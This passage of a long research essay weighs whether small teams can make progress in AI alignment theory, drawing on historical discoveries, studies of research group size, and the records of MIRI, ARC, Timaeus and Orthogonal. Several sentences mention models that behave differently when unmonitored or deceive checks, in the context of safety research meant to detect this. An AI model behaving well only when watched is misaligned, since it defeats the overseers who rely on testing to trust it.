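Einstein could compare his theory with Mercury's orbit, and Zhang's referees could check his proof. Alignment theorists can check their proofs too, but a correct proof about the wrong definition of safety could be useless, and no calculation will reveal that the definition is wrong. ARC is better placed than some because it can check its estimates of a model's behaviour by running the model, though a method that passes this test could still fail on a model that behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. Very long proofs are also less reliable, as the gap in the classification shows, so a small group producing them would need outside readers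 or computer checking.

Most of the successful theorists also started with a clear question. Zhang knew exactly what he wanted to prove, and Church and Turing were answering Hilbert's question. Alignment theorists often have to find the question first. The best precedents for that are computability and cryptography, where small groups found the underlying definitions. But they could test a proposed definition against many known mechanical procedures and broken ciphers, while alignment theorists don't yet have any examples of aligned or misaligned superintelligence to test theirs against.

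Einstein's two big projects illustrate both differences. When he developed general relativity, he had a clear goal and a measurement to test his equations against. His goal for a unified field theory was much vaguer, and he had no comparable measurement to help him choose among many possible equations. He worked with only a few people both times, so group size can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. The quality of the question and the available tests are more plausible explanations, but two projects are too few to prove this.

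None of the five founding theories had a deadline. If theorists had needed a usable framework within three years, only quantum mechanics would have been ready, and its founders could draw on 25 years of partial theories. The atomic bomb did have a deadline, and the United States met it with an enormous workforce, although most of its members built and ran factories. If Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away, the usual pace of small groups is too slow. But alignment theorists aren't starting from zero, and if they have fifteen years, the historical pace is much less worrying.

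Alignment may most resemble the historical cases in its use of existing mathematics. Einstein and Zhang both borrowed their tools. Zhang combined Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım's method with older work on how primes are distributed. Alignment theorists can also borrow from fields far larger than their own. But Einstein knew by 1912 that he needed curved geometry, while alignment theorists still disagree about which mathematics describes their problem. If the right tools already exist, a small group could make fast progress once somebody recognises them.

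The historical cases therefore refute the claim that founding a theory always takes a large team. But a funder can't use them to estimate how likely ten people are to solve a particular problem in alignment. The achievements of Einstein, Shannon and Zhang are compatible with both the concave and S-shaped success curves, because each problem has its own curve. To estimate the success rate, a historian would have to list small groups that worked on similarly vague problems, choose them without knowing how they turned out, and count the ones that failed.

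## Do larger research groups produce better theory?

Unlike a list of famous discoveries, a national research assessment includes weak groups along with strong ones. In the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, expert panels graded the research that universities submitted in 67 subjects, and the government used the grades to allocate research funding. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, used the results to test their model of collaborating pairs and to estimate a critical mass for several sciences.

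### Where the critical mass comes from

In the model, quality means strength per person. For a group of N people, it equals a + b(N − 1)/2, where a is what each person contributes alone and b is what each pair adds. Above the upper size, N_c, quality rises more slowly or not at all.

Suppose that a person working alone produces 1 unit of research a year, each pair of people in a group adds 0.1, and output per person stops rising at 12 people. Each member of a group of 12 or more then produces 1.55 units, and a newcomer adds the same amount. A newcomer to a group of three adds 1.3 units, because the three new pairs add 0.1 each to the 1 unit the newcomer would produce alone. A newcomer to a group of nine adds 1.9. A smaller group gains more from a newcomer than a group of 12 or more does once it has six members, half the number at which output per person stops rising.

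The same reasoning works for any a and b. A newcomer adds a + bn to a small group of n people and a + b(N_c − 1)/2 to a large group. The small group gains more when n is greater than (N_c − 1)/2, or roughly N_c/2, which is the critical mass.

In the example, a group of three is half the critical mass, but each member still produces 1.1 units, 71 percent of what a member of a large group produces. If all three joined a large group, their combined output would rise from 3.3 units to 4.65. That is a good reason to merge, but being small reduces output far less than it does on the illustrative S-shaped curve.

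Berche and colleagues point out that a large group offers as many collaborators as one person can handle. Researchers therefore have reason to join large groups even when a medium-sized one would gain more from them.

The value N_c/2 depends on quality barely changing with size among large groups. Kenna and Berche derive it by comparing a small group and a large group as if both had the same number of people, which does no harm if the large group's size doesn't affect its quality. In large physics groups, quality rises by only 0.05 points per person on a 100-point scale, but in large applied mathematics groups it rises by about 0.3, which is enough to change the result.

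The fitted line for large applied mathematics groups is 31.7 + 0.31N, where N is the group's size, so one more person adds about 31.7 + 0.62N to the group's total. That is 56 points in a group of 40 and 81 points in a group of 80. If the line for small groups starts near zero, a small group needs about ten members, not six, before it gains more from a newcomer than the group of 40 does, and it never gains more than the group of 80 does. These figures are rough because the 31.7 has a margin of error of 12.8, but they show that the critical mass in applied mathematics depends on the size of the large group competing for the newcomer.

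### What the UK assessment showed

The panels sorted each group's research into grades, which Kenna and Berche combined into a single score using the government's funding formula. A group scores 100 if all its work is world-leading, 43 if it is all one grade lower, and 14 if it is all two grades lower. The table gives some results from their longer paper on critical mass, along with the share of the variation in scores that each fitted line accounts for.

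| Subject | Groups | Critical mass | Upper size, N_c | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or less | 4 or less | 29% |
| Applied mathematics, including some theoretical physics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 | 74% |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 3 | 50% |
| Physics, mostly experimental | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 | 53% |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11, 33 or 49 | 41–45% |

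Much of alignment theory is closer to computer science than to the other subjects, but the estimate for computer science is the least useful because three different upper sizes fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche think this is because computer science combines several subjects with different ways of working. Someone who proves theorems about debate between AI systems probably needs fewer colleagues than someone who trains the systems.

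In pure mathematics, the scores follow a single straight line, 28.1 + 0.5N, where N is the size of the group. A group of 4 would score 30.1 and a group of 40 would score 48.1. Ten groups of four would have a total strength of 1,204, compared with 1,924 for one group of forty, so they would achieve 63 percent as much with the same number of people. The slope is uncertain, and across its margin of error that figure ranges from 55 to 73 percent.

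Kenna and Berche take the missing bend to mean that even the smallest group in the data, which had four people, was already past its upper size, so they put the critical mass at two or less. Their main evidence is that the line resembles the one for large groups in applied mathematics and that pure mathematicians usually publish alone or in pairs. But the line would also be straight if no group had yet reached its upper size, in which case pure mathematicians would benefit from much larger departments.

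A "group" here means everyone a university submitted in a subject, usually its permanent staff. Some of these people may never work together, so the estimates describe departments better than they describe teams. ARC has five researchers, which is slightly below the critical mass for applied mathematics and above the one for pure mathematics. However, ARC's researchers share a programme, while the members of a five-person mathematics department might all work on unrelated ones.

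In *Why 13 and 25 are magic numbers for physicists*, Kenna told Physics World that someone building a department from scratch should aim for groups of the upper size, 13 for theorists and 25 for experimentalists. That advice is sound only if a group's size affects its quality.

### Does size cause quality?

Quality could also affect size. Good departments attract good researchers and win money to hire more of them. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but argue it can't be the main cause. If it were, they say, quality and size would rise together without a bend until the best groups reached the maximum score.

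This argument isn't decisive. A famous department may stop growing because its university won't pay for more positions. A very large department may run out of outstanding candidates and hire good ones instead. Either would flatten the line even if colleagues had no effect on one another.

The panels may also have favoured large, well-known departments. Kenna and Berche reply that they found similar bends in philosophy, archaeology and languages, where assessors have different traditions from those in science. But a famous name can impress assessors in any subject. Other checks would not detect such a bias, though they do show that the estimates are stable. The critical mass for applied mathematics changes only from 6.2 to 6.3 under a later funding formula that gives more weight to world-leading work, and to 6.1 without the two largest, highest-scoring groups.

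Berche and colleagues acknowledge that studies measuring quality by citations have found no critical mass, but they think citations are a poor measure. In physics, the correlation between departments' citation scores and the panel's quality scores was only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That shows that at least one of the two measures is poor, but not which one.

Individual departments also differ widely from the average. Lancaster University submitted 26 physicists and came first for quality, while Cambridge submitted 141, more than any other university.

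### The dismissals of 1933

Economists have tried to separate the effect of colleagues from the tendency of good researchers to gather in the same places. They look for events that removed colleagues for reasons unrelated to the work of those who stayed.

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 40 percent of its physicists and almost 60 percent of its mathematicians, but none of its chemists. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) uses data from 1925 to 1938 on the scientists who stayed in Germany to compare departments that had dismissals with departments that had none.

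Waldinger found no sign in any of the three subjects that the scientists who lost colleagues fell behind the others after 1933. They should have fallen behind if colleagues make one another more productive. Neither the number nor the quality of colleagues had a detectable effect on a scientist's publications in leading journals. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the output of their local peers.

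Disruption and perhaps extra teaching would have lowered the remaining scientists' output, so they can't explain why it held up. Some experimenters might have made up for lost colleagues by taking over their laboratories, but Waldinger also found no effect on mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who didn't need laboratories. The result was the same when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same specialism, who numbered 3.5 per department on average.

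Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce output, by about 13 percent for physicists and about 16.5 percent for chemists. Only the loss of recent co-authors had an effect. Output fell even when Waldinger excluded the papers that the two had written together, so the loss of joint work doesn't fully explain the decline. Most of the lost co-authors had worked at other universities. Waldinger couldn't run the same test on mathematicians, because only one of those who stayed had lost a co-author.

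These results are hard to reconcile with Kenna and Berche's view that most of a group's quality comes from contact between its members. The conflict may be weaker in mathematics, where the predicted effect is small. Göttingen lost 11 mathematicians, which would have reduced the department from about 19 people to 8. According to the line for pure mathematics, quality should have fallen by about 15 percent. But German mathematicians published only about one paper every three years in the leading journals, so a 15 percent fall would mean one fewer paper per person every twenty years, which Waldinger might not have been able to detect.

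Students depended much more on the people around them. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the same dismissals to study people taking doctorates in mathematics. The measure of faculty quality was the average number of citations per professor. An increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly the step from an average department to one in the top sixth, had large effects:

- The chance that a student's dissertation appeared in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points.
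- The chance that the student eventually became a full professor rose by 10 percentage points.
- The student's work received 6.3 more citations over a lifetime, when the average was about 11.

In an abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes the contrast to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their own university. An established professor can write to a collaborator in another city, but a student may not know whom to write to.

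This could be a serious problem for a small field. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and ARC has only five permanent researchers to look after its visitors. Alignment theory could have enough people to make progress on today's problems but too few good supervisors to train the next generation. A funder who wanted to fix that would pay for doctoral places with strong theorists rather than for putting forty established theorists in one building.

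### The Soviet mathematicians who stayed

Of the 12,224 mathematicians active in the Soviet Union before it collapsed, 1,051 later moved abroad. In the decade before 1992, these emigrants had published about twice as many papers each as those who stayed. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), Borjas and Doran studied how their departure affected the 11,173 who remained.

Borjas and Doran separately measured the loss of people who worked on the same topics, people in the same department, and co-authors. The departures weren't random, since an emigrant's strongest colleagues might also have had offers from abroad. Borjas and Doran therefore predicted each mathematician's losses from the share of peers with recognisably Jewish surnames. Jewish mathematicians had more reason to leave because of Soviet antisemitism, and Israel offered them citizenship. Of the mathematicians with such surnames, 17.4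 percent emigrated, compared with 7.8 percent of the others.

Mathematicians published more after rivals working on the same topics emigrated. Those who stayed published 7 to 8 percent more papers a year when the share of emigrants among people working on their topics was 10 percentage points higher. This may be partly because the emigrants left space in Russian-language journals. But those who stayed also published more in about forty leading international journals, where the departures would have freed little space. They may also have gained jobs, research money or students.

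Losing colleagues from the same department had no consistent effect on a mathematician's output, and neither did losing an average co-author. But among the 5 percent of mathematicians who had the best co-authors, output fell by 8 percent for every 10 percent of their co-authors who emigrated.

The extra papers researchers publish after losing rivals are a poor argument for keeping alignment theory small. If two people are racing to prove the same theorem and one leaves, the other publishes one more paper, but everyone else learns the same theorem. Borjas and Doran measured how much each person published, while a funder wants to know how much the whole field discovers. Their result is a better warning about hiring without expanding the budget, because a newcomer's papers may partly replace someone else's if the number of jobs and grants stays fixed.

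Both natural experiments suggest that established theorists benefit from a few excellent collaborators but gain little from merely having more colleagues nearby. This is evidence against Resolution's view that science moves fastest when talented people share a building, but it isn't very strong. Both experiments measured what happens when existing colleagues leave, and existing collaborators can often continue by letter. Neither experiment measured how many collaborations begin only because two people work on the same corridor, and Resolution's case for bringing different areas together depends on new collaborations.

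### Do small teams make more disruptive discoveries?

Another measure of size is the number of authors on a paper, though this counts only the team that wrote it, which may be three people from a department of eighty. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Their study covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, according to *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025).

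The evidence comes from the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors. For a given paper, the index uses three counts of later papers:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

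The index is

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. Shannon's 1948 paper on communication would score highly if later engineers cited it without also citing the papers by Nyquist and Hartley that it built on.

Authors can change their score by changing the length of their bibliography. Suppose that 60 later papers cite only your paper, 20 cite both it and one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. Your score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. Suppose you had also cited two popular textbooks, and 15 of the 60 papers cite one of them too. Then 45 papers cite only yours and 35 cite both yours and a reference. Another 200 papers cite a textbook but not your paper, which raises the number citing only the references to 220. Your score is now (45 − 35)/300, or 0.03, although your discovery is the same.

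Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli challenged the 2019 result in 2024. They controlled for the number of references and citations, counted only the citations that a paper received in its first five years, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they used the same statistical model and counted citations over ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive. They compared small teams' papers to "sleeping beauties", because other scientists often take a decade or longer to recognise them.

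Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams' advantage on the disruption index mostly reflects how many references papers cite. They analysed about 60 million papers and found that the index falls steeply as the number of references grows, becoming negative at about 11 references and reaching its lowest point at about 30. When they shuffled the citations between papers, which destroyed any real information about disruption, about 85 percent of the fall remained. Larger teams usually cite more, so the index puts them at a disadvantage whatever they discovered.

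To remove the disadvantage, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until their bibliographies matched those of single-author papers. The index had fallen as teams grew, but after the deletions it rose with team size. It rose whether they counted citations over two years or thirty, so short citation windows can't explain the reversal.

The deletions may have given large teams a new advantage, though. If a team cites 40 papers and the procedure keeps 15, it has a 62.5 percent chance of deleting the team's closest predecessor. Later papers that cite both the team and this predecessor may then count as evidence of disruption. A single author who cites 15 papers keeps all of them. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper has, and they present the test as a diagnosis of the index, not as a measurement of team size's effects.

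Their explanation also fits recent papers better than older ones. From the 1970s through the 1990s, single authors had the longest bibliographies on average. In the 1980s, for example, they cited an average of 24.7 papers, compared with 22.3 for teams of ten or more. The main deletion test used papers from before 1990, although Huang and Xie report similar results from samples that extend into the 2010s.

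They also propose a different index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and takes the average, so a long bibliography no longer increases R automatically. On this index, larger teams are more disruptive in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one 98 percent of the time on the new index, compared with 73 percent on the original.

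However, the new index rises with a paper's own citation count. Suppose 100 papers cite one of your paper's references but not your paper. If 10 other papers cite yours, it scores 10/110, or 0.09. If 1,000 do, it scores 0.91. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and Huang and Xie note that larger teams tend to receive more citations too. Large teams' apparent advantage may therefore come partly from being cited more.

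The 2019 result is no longer good evidence that small teams are better at founding new theories, because so much of it could come from how the index treats references. The reversed result isn't good evidence for large teams either. Huang and Xie say they haven't estimated the effect of adding an author, and large teams may have better equipment or choose different topics. Very little of the dispute concerns theory in particular. Only one of the thirteen checks that Lin and colleagues list from the 2019 study separated theoretical articles from methodological ones, and it included just 1,502 theoretical articles.

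### From established fields to a new one

All these researchers studied groups inside large disciplines. Four pure mathematicians at a small university can use theorems from thousands of others, send their proofs to expert referees and hire students trained elsewhere. The Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind still had more than 10,000 colleagues in their own country. The evidence therefore concerns how large a team should be, and doesn't show whether a whole field of a few dozen people is too small. Answering that would require comparing many young fields of different sizes, including those that died out.

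The measures also work best where researchers share a paradigm. The UK's panels could grade mathematics because mathematicians largely agree about what counts as an important theorem. Alignment researchers disagree about whether some of their most prominent programmes are making progress, so a panel's grades would depend heavily on who sat on it. A disruption index can't be calculated until later papers cite the work. If small teams' ideas need a decade to attract attention, the index might not identify the best alignment theory of 2026 until after 2036, which would be little help to a funder choosing between groups now.

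Average quality may be the wrong measure for a hedge. If ten groups each produce one useful but minor result, an assessment might give them the same average score as ten groups of which nine produce nothing and one solves the central problem, or even a higher score. Someone paying for worst-case theory would much prefer the second set. Berche and colleagues describe their model as a theory of averages and say that brilliant researchers working alone still exist, especially in pure mathematics. The model doesn't predict how often such people succeed.

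The evidence is more useful against the claim that a team of about ten is far too small to do good theoretical work. None of these studies found a size below which established researchers achieve almost nothing. If alignment theorists work like pure or applied mathematicians, a team of ten is above the estimated critical mass. If they work more like experimental physicists, ten is slightly below the estimate for that field, and they would probably do somewhat better in a larger group. ARC, which develops mathematical estimates and then has to check them against real neural networks, may fall between the two.

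## What have small alignment theory groups produced?

A few small alignment theory groups have existed long enough to have a track record. None has changed how companies train frontier models, but they got stuck at different points, and more people would probably have helped some much more than others.

### MIRI and logical induction

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned to full-time technical research in 2013, and spent $1.65 million in 2015. Its best-known result, from 2016, fills a gap in probability theory.

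Under the ordinary rules of probability, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Nobody can reason like that. For example, the axioms determine whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, but nobody has calculated that digit, so a sensible person gives 7 a 10 percent chance. MIRI wanted a theory of such judgements because an AI system will often have to reason about calculations that are too long to carry out, including its own future reasoning.

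Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues imagined a stock market for mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved, so its price works as a probability. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" sell for 30 cents for each of many distant digits of pi. A trader who sells one share on each of a thousand digits collects $300 and later pays out about $100, for a profit of about $200. The profit keeps growing as long as the shares stay overpriced.

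A logical inductor is a method of setting prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a share pays $1 when a particular digit of pi is 7, its price must therefore approach 10 cents for digits that nobody has calculated yet. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can follow such a method. The method simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and finds prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing. They also proved that the prices eventually obey the ordinary rules of probability.

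The theorem is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the guarantee sets no limit on how long the market might take to correct a mistake. Other agent foundations researchers have built on the theorem, but nobody uses it to train AI models.

### What reviewers thought of MIRI's work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, assessed the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, and eight outside academics shared the reviews, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper on software that checks proofs. Its advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one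 to three years.

MIRI spent roughly $2.6 million in those 18 months, but the money also paid for operations and other research, so it is a bit unfair to call these results terrible value for the full sum. The funder had also asked for work by newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute. MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Logical induction was one of the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up. Two people reviewed it after a presentation, but no outside academic did.

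The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This fits Waldinger's finding that doctoral students' success depends heavily on the quality of their professors. It suggests that MIRI lacked experienced supervisors and that hiring more beginners wouldn't have fixed that.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. One reason was MIRI's slow progress. The other was that most of Open Philanthropy's advisers didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. If the advisers were right, six more researchers would have produced more theorems without reducing the risk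 much. But Open Philanthropy called this judgement tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser.

### Did MIRI do better with more money?

In 2016 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that a budget of $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. He would have put any money beyond that into prizes for solving open problems. MIRI's own plan for a well-funded research institute was therefore about the size of the hedge in question here.

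MIRI (2016) expected a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and a $300,000 donation to help it double its research team again. Open Philanthropy then increased its support to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*). By then, an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

MIRI used the following years for a new, more engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writes that MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 made policy and communications its main priorities. Its leaders thought that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed,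 and that superintelligence might arrive too soon. They had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they expected. The researchers MIRI polled in late 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

MIRI spent its extra money on a new programme, separate from agent foundations, and that programme failed. This is some evidence against the view that MIRI only needed more money, but it didn't test whether a larger team would have made faster progress in agent foundations. MIRI also kept much of the new research private, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out why it failed.

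Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt to align superintelligence at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather find ways to make people smarter and have those people work on alignment. If the problem is that hard, doubling the number of ordinary theorists wouldn't help much, and MIRI's leaders didn't see a shortage of people as the main obstacle. At least one colleague disagreed and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

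### How ARC estimates behaviour without testing it

ARC is about as big financially as MIRI was a decade ago. At the midpoint of ARC's salary range, its five researchers would cost around $1.75 million a year.

ARC first became known for an idea called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a burglar tampers with a security camera, and an AI system correctly predicts that the footage will look normal. The system may have worked out that a robbery is happening, but its prediction doesn't reveal this. ARC wanted a way to make the system report what it knows. Outside researchers have taken up related ideas from ARC, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, a method for noticing when a model produces a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. The review by Arb Research lists work that applies this method to language models.

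Since about 2025, ARC has concentrated on predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on many inputs and counting what happens. Sampling works badly for rare disasters. A model that behaves well a million times in a row could easily still have a failure rate of one in a million, which is far too high for a system that billions of people use every day.

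*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by eregis, a physicist who visited ARC for two weeks, gives an example of what understanding a model could add to testing it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and an analysis of the model shows that each has less than a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of occurring. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is below 10⁻³⁰, which nobody could run enough tests to establish.

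Mechanistic estimation starts with much easier questions, such as the average output of one artificial neuron. A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who ran the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. With 10,000 inputs, the error would be about 0.006. The formula gives the exact answer immediately.

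An estimator can apply formulas like this to a whole network layer by layer, using what it has calculated about one layer to estimate the averages and correlations in the next. This works best in wide networks, where each neuron adds up many small contributions and the total roughly follows a bell curve. But the approximation errors can build up in a deep network.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks of a given design. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network and to every part of it, because a deceptive model could behave well on every input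 that anyone checks.

### How far has ARC got?

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that ARC's approach can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are one of the simplest kinds of neural network.) Wu and colleagues don't know whether the approach can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when someone needs a very precise answer.

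Trained networks are harder still. Random weights tend to average out in predictable ways, but training adds structure that a formula for random weights would miss. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator to need information from the training process to find this structure. It would also have to handle realistic inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, which don't follow a bell curve.

ARC practises on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has only 432 parameters. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet explain "even the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A trillion-parameter model has more than two billion times as many parameters as the 432-parameter one.

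One commenter replied that they had already explained that network by calculating its accuracy from its weights. Their result agreed with sampling to six decimal places. That isn't enough for ARC, which wants a method that avoids sampling at every step and that a computer can apply to much larger networks without a person studying each one.

ARC's own researchers are nevertheless encouraged. On the Alignment Research Center blog, one of them wrote that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. The 2026 result suggests that this wasn't just a feeling. But faster progress than in previous years can still be much too slow. Winer lists four things that ARC needs for its full plan:

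- estimators that work on many kinds of network;
- tools that detect structure as training adds it;
- a way to handle real-world inputs;
- a mathematical definition of the behaviour that developers want.

ARC has made most of its visible progress on the estimators, but only for some networks. No company trains models this way yet.

### What happened when 311 entrants tried ARC's problem?

In the summer of 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to predict the average outputs of random networks from their weights. The main phases offered $150,000 in prizes, which is less than half the annual cost of one ARC researcher. The contest attracted far more people than ARC could hire.

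The contest allowed sampling as well as formulas. In its six-week first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who came 133rd out of 311, reviewed the published write-ups and found that clever sampling had won, ahead of formula-only methods. Several teams used a set of 66,048 carefully spaced inputs, and one participant proved that this set was within 0.023 percent of the best possible for methods of its kind. Two teams that used formulas found that multiplying their formula's answer by about 0.992 made the score three times better, but nobody could explain why.

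One team also worked out how much better the formulas could get. They replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, which they knew because they had built the test networks themselves. Even this version would have come only about fifth, so hundreds of people could have spent years improving the approximations without winning.

This result depends on the shape of the network. jamesrahenry tested other shapes and found that formulas beat ordinary sampling up to about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide. In networks 1,024 neurons wide, they were still ahead beyond 48 layers. The first phase happened to use a shape where the two were almost equal. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specified networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which should favour formulas. An August entry, *Complementary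 Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave a formula's answer three times the weight of a sampling estimate and reported a score almost 25 percent better than its baseline. Submissions closed in October.

The contest shows that extra people can make quick progress on a problem from alignment theory when someone states it precisely and scores the answers. The Polymath project on prime gaps was similar. But most of the progress in the first phase was on sampling, which ARC ultimately wants to replace, and none was on trained networks.

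ARC could probably use more theorists too. Winer describes the search for new estimators as "extremely parallelizable". One academic could study transformers, the design behind chatbots, while another studies a problem from condensed matter physics, and ARC learns something new from each system. According to eregis, ARC also shares an office building with 15 to 20 other safety organisations, so it is less isolated than a group its size might be.

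This work would matter little if ARC's approach can't succeed. Christiano describes the approach as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the second bet fails, more estimators for random networks won't make the approach work. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would make ARC easier to evaluate than most theory groups.

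### Timaeus and the shape of a loss landscape

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which Timaeus applies to neural networks. The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. In this theory, a solution is simpler when more settings give nearly the best score.

If a network has a single parameter w, whose best value is 0, and its error is w², then w must lie between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the error below 0.0001. If the error is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

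The theory predicts when a learner will switch from a simple solution to a more complicated one. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner roughly prefers the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average error. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.02 and a learning coefficient of 5, while an accurate one has no error and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores 55 and the accurate one 138, so the crude one wins. With 10,000 examples, the scores are 246 and 184, and the learner switches. Timaeus hopes to detect such changes during training, in case one of them is the point at which a model learns to deceive people.

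Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient of a real network by nudging its parameters and seeing how quickly the error rises. In small transformers, changes in the estimated coefficient coincided with stages in what the models had learned. In newer work listed by Arb Research, Einar Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and found that the coefficient was closely related to how much a model could be compressed. Philipp Kreer and colleagues used related mathematics to develop a method that traces which training examples influence a model's behaviour and works on models with billions of parameters.

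Timaeus has come much closer than ARC to applying its methods to large models, but it is answering easier questions. Measuring how complex a model is, or which examples influenced it, doesn't tell you whether it is safe. The theory also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by making many small adjustments, which can lead to different solutions. Joar Skalse has argued that the theory doesn't really explain why networks do well on new inputs.

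The method has spread beyond its founders, but it hasn't become a normal part of training frontier models. A larger organisation could plausibly help change that, because applying the method to the strongest models takes engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the models during training. Resolution, which Timaeus's researchers helped to found, hopes to provide all three.

### Orthogonal, a very small attempt

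In 2023 Leake announced Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations research. Its founder already had a grant and several other researchers intended to work full-time, but the organization was still looking for funding. Leake expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within months to years.

Orthogonal's main proposal was the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. In the proposed setup, a researcher receives a question in a computer file, thinks about it for a week, and saves an answer in another file. QACI is an attempt to define mathematically what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. An AI system could then aim for whatever the researcher would have recommended after careful thought, without anyone writing down human values directly.

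This definition is difficult to construct because it has to pick out one particular file on one computer from a mathematical description of the whole universe. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a section for posts on this "blob location problem". Solving it completely would still leave the problem of building an AI system that pursues the formal goal.

The optimistic timetable was not met, and more than three years later nobody trains AI systems with QACI. Arb Research's 2025 review doesn't include QACI among its theoretical agendas, though it covers agendas with as few as three people. Orthogonal left a patchy public record. It planned to keep some posts unlisted in case they helped people build dangerous AI, and Leake later unlisted others for similar reasons.

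More staff might have helped Orthogonal find the flaws in QACI sooner, but a few good critics could have done the same. There is little sign that forty people would have turned the proposal into a working method.

### Too few people, too hard, or the wrong approach?

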